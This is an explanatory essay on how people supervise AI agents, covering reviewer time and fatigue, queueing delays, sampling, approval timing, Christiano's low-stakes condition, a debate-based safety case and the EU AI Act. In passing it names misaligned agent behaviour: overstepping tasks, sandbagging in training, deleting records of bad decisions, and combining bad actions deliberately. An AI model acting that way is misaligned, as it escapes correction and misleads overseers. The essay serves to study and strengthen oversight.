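If 2% of outputs contain an error and the organisation hires enough reviewers to keep *d* at 80% as volume grows, undetected errors still rise from about 0.3 a day at 72 outputs to 2 a day at 500. A more accurate model lowers *p*, but if *p* halves while the number of outputs triples, undetected errors still rise by half. The organisation also sees only the *Vpd* errors that its reviewers catch. If they begin to miss more, its records will show fewer errors, just as they would if the model had improved.

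Whether to skim every output or read a few properly depends on how soon the reviewer can start finding errors. Suppose she has six hours to check 500 outputs containing 10 errors, and would catch 80% of errors by spending five minutes on each output. She has time to read 72 outputs this way, or to skim all 500 for 43 seconds each. If she finds errors at a constant rate from the first second, skimming catches about 21% of them, or about 2 errors, while reading 72 outputs properly catches about 1.2. If she first needs 30 seconds to understand what an output is about, skimming catches only about 0.8.

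Five minutes may be far too little to review the work of an AI agent, which carries out tasks over many steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, excluded seven records of agent runs because each was longer than 200,000 characters, too long for any person or model to read in one pass. Reading that much text at an ordinary pace takes roughly two to three and a half hours. A reviewer who reads only the end could miss the original fault, which came a median of 18% of the way through the 95 failed runs they analysed. A language model annotated these runs and may have misplaced some faults.

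Naito is mainly concerned with institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices and courts. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps more, so Naito proposes capping the amount of work admitted for review. A company that runs its own agents has the easier option of running fewer of them.

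### Waiting starts before capacity runs out

Even when a reviewer has enough time on average, outputs can wait a long time because they arrive unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, outputs arrive at random at an average rate λ, and one reviewer takes them in order at an average rate μ, with some reviews randomly longer than others. The average time from arrival to verdict is

1 / (μ − λ).

A reviewer who averages five minutes per output can complete 12 an hour. If six outputs arrive an hour, they get a verdict after ten minutes on average. If eleven arrive, the average rises to an hour. The reviewer is still idle for a twelfth of the time, but she can't use a quiet half-hour in the morning to review outputs that arrive in the afternoon. If 12 or more arrive an hour, the queue keeps growing.

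Part of this delay comes from the assumption that some reviews take much longer than others. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average delay at eleven arrivals an hour would be about 32 minutes. Averages also don't show how many verdicts arrive late. In the original model, if each verdict is due within 30 minutes, 5% of outputs miss the deadline at six arrivals an hour and 61% at eleven.

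A queue can therefore lead to a time limit that nobody planned. At eleven arrivals an hour, cutting the average review from 5 minutes to 2.5 reduces the average delay from an hour to less than five minutes. A manager who tracks only delays will see a large improvement, even if the reviewer now misses more errors.

### What patent examiners do with less time

The best field evidence about time per item comes from the United States patent office. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used the fact that examiners are expected to work faster as they rise in rank. Each promotion cuts the hours allotted to an application by 10% to 15%. In an earlier version, Frakes and Wasserman reported that the allotment falls from 19.7 to 10.2 hours for compound tools and from 45.1 to 23.4 hours for artificial intelligence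 between the lowest and highest ranks studied.

They followed individual examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Comparing each examiner's decisions before and after a promotion removes the differences between strict and lenient examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners should not receive better applications than before. Some pay rises leave the allotted hours unchanged, and examiners reach each promotion after different lengths of service, which helps to separate the effect of time from the effects of pay and experience.

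Frakes and Wasserman found that when patent examiners' allotted time fell by about half, their grant rates rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, or 15% to 28%. These figures imply that examiners initially granted about two thirds of applications, so the share they refused fell by roughly 30% to 60%. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and issued fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner must combine several earlier documents.

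A higher grant rate could be an improvement if examiners had been too strict before. Frakes and Wasserman think this unlikely, because inventors who received American patents after these promotions were less often granted patents for the same inventions by the European and Japanese offices, which spend more on each application. This evidence is indirect, since nobody re-examined the same applications with more time. The last two promotions also let examiners sign off on more of their own work, so part of the change at those ranks may come from weaker supervision.

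A shortage of time probably also leads reviewers to approve more bad AI output when approving is easier than refusing. American law presumes that a patent application is valid, so an examiner who can't give a reason for refusing it has to grant it. Similarly, a person can often approve an AI agent's request with one click, but has to find a problem before refusing. If unreviewed requests were refused by default, a shortage of time might block good work instead.

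The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Patent examiners are specialists who have ten hours or more for an application, while someone supervising an agent may have seconds. Models can also be trained in ways that make their errors harder for judges to find, and patent applicants don't go through such training. Both differences suggest hurried approval of AI output could be worse than the patent figures imply, but we can't tell from the patent study by how much.

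### When each request tires the reviewer

The capacity condition treats every minute of review as equally good. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, instead models a reviewer who gets worse with each request for approval. Her chance of stopping a dangerous action is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *K*)),

where *n* is the number of requests she has reviewed and *K* the number she can review before she starts to tire. If *K* is 25, she stops every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. By the 45th request her chance is down to 60%, and from the 65th onwards it stays at 20%.

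Turan applied this to 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to be hard to classify, and labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. Rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored below a threshold went ahead automatically, and the simulated reviewer saw the rest.

| Requests before tiring (*K*) | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if she sees everything |
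|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending fewer requests leaves the reviewer less tired when a dangerous one arrives. But it also lets some dangerous actions through without review, so sending too few is harmful.

Turan acknowledges that this result comes from modelling and involved no human reviewers. The benefit of sending fewer requests follows from the assumption that people tire in this way, and the formula has no term for rest. The labels are also open to dispute. When Turan had a language model classify the actions in the roles of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately on which actions were risky.

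The evidence that people tire of approving requests is stronger than the evidence for this curve. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. They also describe experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They recommend training reviewers to recognise fatigue and rotating reviewers to protect their attention.

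Rest won't help reviewers who have little reason to be careful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who means to be thorough.

The share of requests that users approve is a poor measure of either problem. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a careful user approves 97 and one who never reads them approves 100. An approval rate of 97% therefore shows very little about how well users supervise the agent. A developer could learn more by planting a few requests that users ought to refuse and counting how many they approve.

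### Checking a random sample

If the reviewer picks 72 of the day's 500 outputs at random, she can read each one properly. But if 2% of the outputs contain errors, her sample will include only 1.4 of the 10 errors on average, and she will catch 1.2. Random sampling is better for estimating how often the system makes errors than for catching them, though one day's sample gives only a rough estimate. If she finds one error in 72 outputs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 7%.

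Ratings from a model can make the estimate of average quality more precise. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having a model rate every output and people rate a sample, with more human effort on the kinds of output the model rates less reliably. If the model's ratings account for half of the variation in people's ratings, then by a standard formula from survey sampling, human ratings of 72 out of 500 outputs give as precise an average as about 126 would without the model. However, the reviewer still can't tell from the average which unread outputs are wrong.

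### Sending only the uncertain cases

A quick check of the kind described earlier can send the reviewer only the outputs most likely to be wrong. If it flags a share *s* of the outputs with errors and a share *f* of the correct ones, the share that goes to review, as *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) sets out for AI agents' work, is

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

With errors in 2% of outputs, *s* at 80% and *f* at 10%, the reviewer receives 57 of the 500 outputs. These include 8 of the 10 errors, and she catches about 6 of them, compared with about 1 if she reviewed a random sample. If *f* rises to 20%, she receives 106 outputs and can't keep up. When errors are rare, false alarms make up most of her work, so reducing them may be the best way to save her time.

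The cases that reach her are also likely to be harder than average, so *L* may rise as *V* falls. If the 57 flagged outputs take ten minutes each, they need 570 minutes, and she has 360. Selection worked well in *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (2023), where people checked only the machine transcriptions that were hardest to label. When two people checked the same image, both agreed with the machine only about a third of the time, so most of the checking was worthwhile. They disagreed with each other in 8.9% of cases, and the researchers decided that one reviewer was enough. But reading a short table entry is much easier than judging an agent's work.

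How much review an AI system needs can depend as much on how well its stated confidence predicts its errors as on how many errors it makes. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence in each answer, and answers below a threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers set each threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half, requiring 95% statistical confidence that at least 76% of final answers would be right.

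Unaided, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed review in 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 in only 29.6%. The difference comes from their stated confidence. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, Sonnet 5 had more confidence in the right one about 68% of the time, and GPT-5.4 about 60%, where 50% would be useless. The overall reliability is

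*ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*,

where *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* the share of those that are right, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The published results imply that *a* was about 84% for Sonnet 5 and 78% for GPT-5.4. With 500 cases a day at five minutes each, Sonnet 5 would need about two reviewers and GPT-5.4 almost three.

No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would produce the right answer 90% of the time, however many cases arrived. They also calculated the minimum accuracy reviewers would need on the cases they received for each system to meet the target. It was 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5. If a heavy workload cut the reviewers' accuracy from 90% to 75%, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target but GPT-5.4 would not.

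The exact review percentages also depend on how fine-grained a system's confidence scores are. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values, and only reviewing every case met the researchers' requirement. Developers could use another signal, such as whether the system gives the same answer when run again. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026), agreement across five runs was a markedly better guide than the probability the model assigned to its own words, but it required five complete consultations for each case. Neither signal helps detect an error that the system makes confidently every time.

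A good estimate of which answers are wrong does not settle which of them to check first. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a set of 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and allowed enough reviewing time to check 144 (20%). Random checking left 80% of the wrong answers unread, and checking the highest-risk answers first left 60.5%. This is close to the minimum of 60%, because 144 reviews can cover at most 40% of the 360 wrong answers.

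Park and colleagues then ranked answers by risk, severity and how easily someone could correct them from the evidence. This found about as many errors as ranking by risk alone, but a fixed rule could correct about 102 of them, compared with 43. The new ranking favoured answers with wrong numbers and missed every answer in the main test that overstated the scope of its evidence. It also left more severity-weighted harm unreviewed than the risk ranking did. Ease of correction is a poor reason to check an answer first if the supervisor can simply reject bad answers.

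### Reviewing in batches

Grouping similar outputs saves time because the reviewer only has to learn the background once. Suppose a reviewer spends two of the five minutes learning about the project and three checking the output. Reviewing six outputs from the same project together then takes 20 minutes instead of 30, so the reviewer can handle 108 a day instead of 72. However, grouping delays some reviews. If the project produces six outputs an hour, the first one in each batch waits an average of 50 minutes for the other five.

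Batching can also mean asking a reviewer to approve one plan instead of 40 separate commands. In Turan's model, a reviewer who starts to tire after 25 requests would then stay fresh. But she would be approving a description of the actions before seeing them, and the developers whom Mitchell and colleagues describe already trusted such plans too readily. Even a rested reviewer will approve a dangerous command if the plan doesn't mention it.

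## When an agent acts before the supervisor answers

A reviewer with enough time to check every output can still answer too late, like the reviewer who was at lunch when an AI system paid out on a misread contract. Such delays are more harmful with agents because they keep acting until someone stops them. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 12 actions during a one-minute delay and 8,640 during a 12-hour delay.

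### Before, during or after the action

A supervisor can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent and stop it when something looks wrong, or review the work afterwards.

| Supervision | Who waits | What can go wrong in the gap | Suitable actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The agent and anyone who needs its work | The situation changes, so the approved action no longer fits | Payments, deletions, messages to outsiders |
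| Watching, with the power to stop | The supervisor, who has to keep paying attention | The agent carries on until she notices the problem and stops it | Actions that do harm gradually |
| Review afterwards | Anyone who needs to know that the work is right | The agent repeats its mistake, and other people rely on the result | Drafts, code in a separate copy, other work that is easy to undo |

Approval can take longer than the work itself. If an agent needs 40 minutes for a task and asks for approval ten times, and the supervisor takes 15 minutes to answer each request, the task takes more than three hours. If the supervisor instead watches the agent work and needs 30 seconds to notice a mistake and press stop, the agent takes about six more actions in that time.

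Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that a request for consent is too late once the agent has made a payment, sent a message or changed a record. They would have the agent ask only when an action has serious consequences and is hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when the action affects people other than the user, because people who face constant requests stop reading them.

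A rough calculation shows when approval is worth the wait. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *d* the chance that the supervisor catches the mistake, *L* the loss that nobody could repair afterwards, *c* the cost of an hour's waiting and *D* the delay in hours. Approval is worthwhile if

*pdL* > *cD*.

Suppose 1% of an agent's payments are wrong, the supervisor catches 80% of those, and each hour of delay costs $20. For an unrecoverable $10,000 payment, requiring approval saves $80 on average, which justifies waiting up to four hours. For an unrecoverable $50 payment, it saves 40 cents on average, which justifies waiting little more than a minute, even before counting the supervisor's time.

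Public documents often don't make clear where a person could stop an agent. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources about agents. Forty of them clearly described how the agent uses its tools, and 37 clearly described how the system records what the agent does. Only six clearly described where in a task a person or rule can intervene, and only two how to recover from a wrong action. The researchers chose sources with a lot of technical detail, so the sample isn't representative. Developers may also have controls that they don't describe in public.

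### How people supervise agents now

Software developers were among the first people to supervise agents every day, and they seem to do most of this supervision after the agent has acted. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and those who looked at its log mostly glanced at it.

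The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check at the end. For longer runs, some developers relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long running time. One had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour the agent began doing things nobody had asked for.

Catching a mistake during a run didn't always save time. One developer had to stop an agent, rewrite its instructions and start again because it didn't get back on track after a correction. If a mistake ten minutes into a task forces a restart, noticing it after 12 minutes instead of 60 still saves 48 minutes of the agent's time. But to notice it that early, the developer has to watch for those 12 minutes, and for the whole of every run that goes well.

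Some developers also set limits in advance. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Such limits take effect immediately, but they cover only the mistakes someone anticipated.

The interviews covered only 17 heavy users, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. They show what these users said they did with mid-2025 agents, and can't show how many mistakes the users missed. Developers who give agents longer tasks may also have more reason to watch them.

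*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors for three months while they supervised an AI learning assistant used by 159 students in a university statistics course. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, which the researchers say nobody could have reviewed properly in real time. Each tutor instead read at least five conversations a week from the logs and commented on how the assistant had behaved. If each interaction was one conversation, that minimum would cover about a fifth of them over 12 weeks.

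The student had already read a misleading explanation by the time a tutor saw it. The researchers used the tutors' comments to change the assistant only once, when they rewrote its instructions in the ninth week, so an error that a tutor reported in the second week could continue for almost two months. The lecturer's reason for the delay was to check the quality of the comments before they affected students. The tutors did sometimes contradict one another, and even themselves.

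The delay also affected the tutors. They found the work repetitive and didn't know whether their comments made any difference, even after the assistant changed. For the last few weeks, they could message students whose conversations they had reviewed. This can repair some of the harm from a late verdict if the student reads the message before the exam.

Faas and colleagues expect this kind of delayed review to become more common as agents do more work. They also point out that when a supervisor watches live, their attention drifts if little happens.

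Research on self-driving cars offers some evidence about how quickly an idle supervisor can step in. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in which drivers had to take back control from an automated car. Drivers typically needed a few seconds, and longer if they had been holding a phone or looking away from the road. They were quicker if the situation was urgent or the car alerted them by sound or vibration.

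These times are probably far too short to apply to someone supervising an agent. They measure how soon a driver first brakes, steers or takes the wheel, which may be before she fully understands the situation. A driver can also see most of what she needs by looking up, whereas an agent's supervisor may have to read through hours of its work. The players in Ought's programming relay similarly had to catch up on a stranger's code. The driving studies are better evidence of what lengthens the delay than of how long it will be. A supervisor who is busy with another screen will probably respond late, and a loud alert will do more to help her notice the problem than to help her understand it.

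Many organisations could wait for a supervisor to answer. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in use or on trial. Of the 53 respondents who answered a question about speed, 66% said their agent could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had set no limit. In a separate set of 20 case studies, only five agents had to respond in real time, including some that spoke with people. Others worked through requests in hourly or overnight batches.

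Teams told the researchers that agents taking minutes were still ten times faster than people. The researchers had asked how long users would wait for the agent, not how soon a supervisor answered, but the same tolerance for delay could leave time for approval. If an agent does in five minutes what takes a person 50, a 15-minute wait for approval brings the total to 20 minutes, still less than half the human time.

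In 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025 and reached many respondents through their own professional networks, so the figures may not apply to agents in general or to those in use now.

### When a late correction is good enough

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is acceptable if no mistake can do much damage before someone corrects the system. *Low Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) makes this idea precise for an AI system that makes a series of decisions. The most damage that one decision can do, compared with the best alternative, is ρ. The number of decisions between a given decision and the first one the system makes after being retrained on it is *k*. The situation is *low-stakes* if ρ*k*, the total damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared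 with everything at stake.

Suppose that developers could measure exactly how good each decision was. Christiano argues that by retraining continually they could then keep the total loss, compared with a system that always behaves as intended, within

O(ρ*k*√*T*),

which means at most some constant times ρ*k*√*T*. Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per decision shrinks the longer the system runs. The system may do badly whenever its work changes, but it adapts, and each adaptation costs little.

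For example, an agent might work around the clock, decide 100 refund claims a day, and lose at most $50 on each. It would make 36,500 decisions a year, so it could lose at most $1.825 million in that time. The last column leaves out the unknown constant.

| Retraining | *k* | ρ*k* | ρ*k*√*T* after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 700 | $35,000 | $6.7 million |
| Daily | 100 | $5,000 | $955,000 |
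| Hourly | about 4 | $200 | $38,000 |

With weekly retraining, the formula allows a loss of $6.7 million, even though ρ*k* is less than 2% of the total at stake. This is more than the agent could lose, so the formula guarantees nothing. If the constant is 1, the formula becomes informative only when *T* is larger than *k*², which would take more than 13 years with weekly retraining and 100 days with daily retraining. These are worst-case limits, and an ordinary agent would probably lose much less.

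The delay is measured in decisions, so a faster agent has a longer delay even if the retraining schedule stays the same. If the refund agent started handling 1,000 claims a day, daily retraining would give a *k* of 1,000 instead of 100.

The proof of the guarantee covers a simpler kind of learning problem than training a neural network. Christiano thinks something similar is likely to hold for neural networks, but can't prove it. The guarantee also assumes that developers know how good each decision was, while in practice they have only verdicts from people or models. A manager can reduce *k* by telling reviewers to work faster, but if the reviewers then consistently miss a certain kind of error, retraining will never correct it.

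Christiano doesn't claim that low-stakes situations are safe in every sense. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, thousands of small changes could still add up to serious harm, even if each does little harm alone.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the condition in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Its example is an agent that does AI research inside a company. Developers send a question to an offline data centre, where the agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, on a task that would take people one or two weeks. The agent sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre.

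Nobody reviews individual steps in time to stop them, but the agent can affect the outside world only through what leaves the data centre. Resetting the data centre also keeps the agent from building a harmful plan over many runs. In the version of the sketch that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published online, a simulated person judges debates about every action, and developers retrain the agent on the results after every *k* steps.

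Whether letting an agent act before the supervisor answers is low-stakes depends on how many bad actions it would take to cause serious harm. If 0.1% of actions are bad and the agent takes 5,000 between retrainings, an average of five will be bad. Those five may not matter much if serious harm requires 50 unrelated mistakes, but they would if it requires three. An agent that deliberately combined its bad actions could also do more damage with five than it would through five unrelated mistakes.

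The developers check the paper that leaves the data centre more strictly, because people will act on it. They run several debates about it and use it only if it passes them all. If errors in the debates are independent, a bad paper with a 20% chance of passing one debate has a 0.03% chance of passing five, but a good paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate has only a 77% chance of passing all five. In practice, the same trained model takes part in every debate, so a flaw that it misses once may well get through all five.

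Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could yet make a convincing safety argument of this kind. Among other things, it requires evidence that the agent isn't holding back during training, which researchers don't know how to get reliably.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Christiano measures the loss from a decision by assuming that the system behaves perfectly from then on. So if a later decision can repair a mistake, the loss is only the time and effort of repairing it. When an agent deletes a file, the loss might be the ten minutes it takes to restore a backup, or everything in the file if there is no backup.

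One irreversible action can therefore break the condition for a system that otherwise makes only small decisions. If the refund agent also has the password to an account holding $2 million, ρ rises from $50 to $2 million, because ρ is the most that any available decision could cost, even one the agent would rarely choose. Faster retraining won't solve this, because even if developers retrained the agent after every decision, ρ*k* would be $2 million, more than all the refunds it could get wrong in a year.

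Developers can restore the condition by taking away the password or by requiring approval for payments above a certain size. They can also make the action reversible, for instance by having the bank hold large transfers for 24 hours, which gives the reviewer a day to answer while the agent continues with other work.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on who has seen the result. Shi and DiFranzo point out that someone can restore an earlier version of a program but can't take back a message the agent has already sent about it.

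An agent that can interfere with its own supervision causes a different problem. Christiano's condition is that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources from people. If an agent can delete the record of a bad decision, nobody can later retrain it on that decision.

### Learning from a late verdict

Late feedback also makes it harder to tell which action caused the problem. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a person trains an agent by rewarding or criticising it while it acts. People take a moment to react, so the agent has usually moved on to another action by the time the feedback arrives. TAMER therefore divides each reward or criticism among the agent's recent actions, according to how likely the person was to be reacting to each one.

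Suppose an agent acts every 0.2 seconds and a person takes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond, with every delay in that range equally likely. Three actions could have caused the response, so each gets a third of the credit or blame. Some of the credit or blame from each response goes to the wrong actions, but over many responses the action the person disliked receives the most blame.

A supervisor's reaction time is much less help in finding a faulty action when an agent runs for hours. If she rejects the result of 8,640 actions, her reaction time doesn't show which of them was wrong. Checking the last few actions often won't find the original fault, because it usually came early in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed.

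Developers could divide the blame evenly and rely on comparisons between many runs, but this is slow. Suppose a habit appears in half of the agent's runs and raises the failure rate from 20% to 30%. Under a standard statistical test, developers would need about 290 runs with the habit and 290 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 12 hours each, those runs would take the agent about 7,000 hours, and somebody would have to judge every result.

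Judging each action separately avoids most of this. UK AISI's sketch proposes debates on questions such as whether an action was the right next step. In Knox and Stone's method, the agent chooses the action it predicts the person will approve of most at that moment, without calculating later effects. Both approaches require the judge to foresee an action's consequences, which is harder than seeing how things turned out. A human reviewer could instead start from a bad result and trace it back to the faulty step. This takes the reviewer longer, but one such verdict may be as useful as hundreds of verdicts on whole runs.

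A late verdict may also concern behaviour that the system no longer shows. If developers update an agent every week and reviews take a month, each verdict applies to a version that is about four updates old. Some corrections will address problems that have already disappeared, and new problems will go unreviewed for a month.

### Pausing only part of the work

An agent that is waiting for an answer can often continue with steps that don't depend on it. For example, an agent organising a conference might need approval for the venue deposit. It has 12 other ten-minute tasks left, four of which depend on the venue. The other eight give it 80 minutes of work, so it loses no time if the supervisor answers within an hour. If the delay is longer than the independent work available, the agent loses only the difference.

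The agent could also prepare the four dependent tasks as drafts. If the supervisor refuses one deposit in ten, the agent spends an average of four minutes on drafts it has to throw away. The drafts must have no outside effects, so the agent could write the invitations but not send them. The same principle covers an entire run in the debate sketch's data centre, where all the agent's work remains a draft until the developers accept the paper.

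The plan has to show correctly which steps depend on the supervisor's answer, and mistakes are easy to make. Booking a speaker's train may look unrelated to the deposit until the supervisor chooses a venue in another city. If the agent decides which steps are independent, it may also treat a step as independent because that lets it continue.

An automatic monitor could watch the agent and pause it until a person answers. Like the classifiers that block dangerous actions in games, it would react much faster than a person, but a person would still have to clear each false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flags one action in 1,000, it will pause a run of 8,640 actions about nine times. If the supervisor takes an hour to respond each time, those pauses could add nine hours to a 12-hour run. Pausing only the steps that depend on the flagged action would recover some of that time. Otherwise the operator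 may be tempted to let the agent continue if nobody answers within, say, ten minutes, which would remove the protection whenever the supervisor is asleep.

Stopping can also do harm. An agent that has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database may leave both databases unusable if it stops there. The operator could have the agent check that it has permission before starting the move, or give it a way to restore the old database before it stops.

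### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

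The article sets no general deadline for an overseer to respond, and mostly leaves open whether she acts before, during or after a decision. But when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, nobody may act on the identification until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions.

These duties don't yet apply, and won't apply to every agent. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the rules for high-risk systems will take effect on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but only some count as high-risk, mainly because of what they are used for. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

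In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful that existing requirements can cover agents. They argue that any technical standard for Article 14 will have to address the oversight gap that arises when a system takes many steps by itself. But the standard was still a draft in early 2026, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

Recruitment is one case where the timing matters. An agent that ranks job applicants, which Nannini and colleagues class as high-risk, may also send the rejections. The overseer can use a stop button to prevent further rejections, but not to recall those already sent. She can reverse those decisions by writing to the applicants again, but by then some may have taken other jobs.
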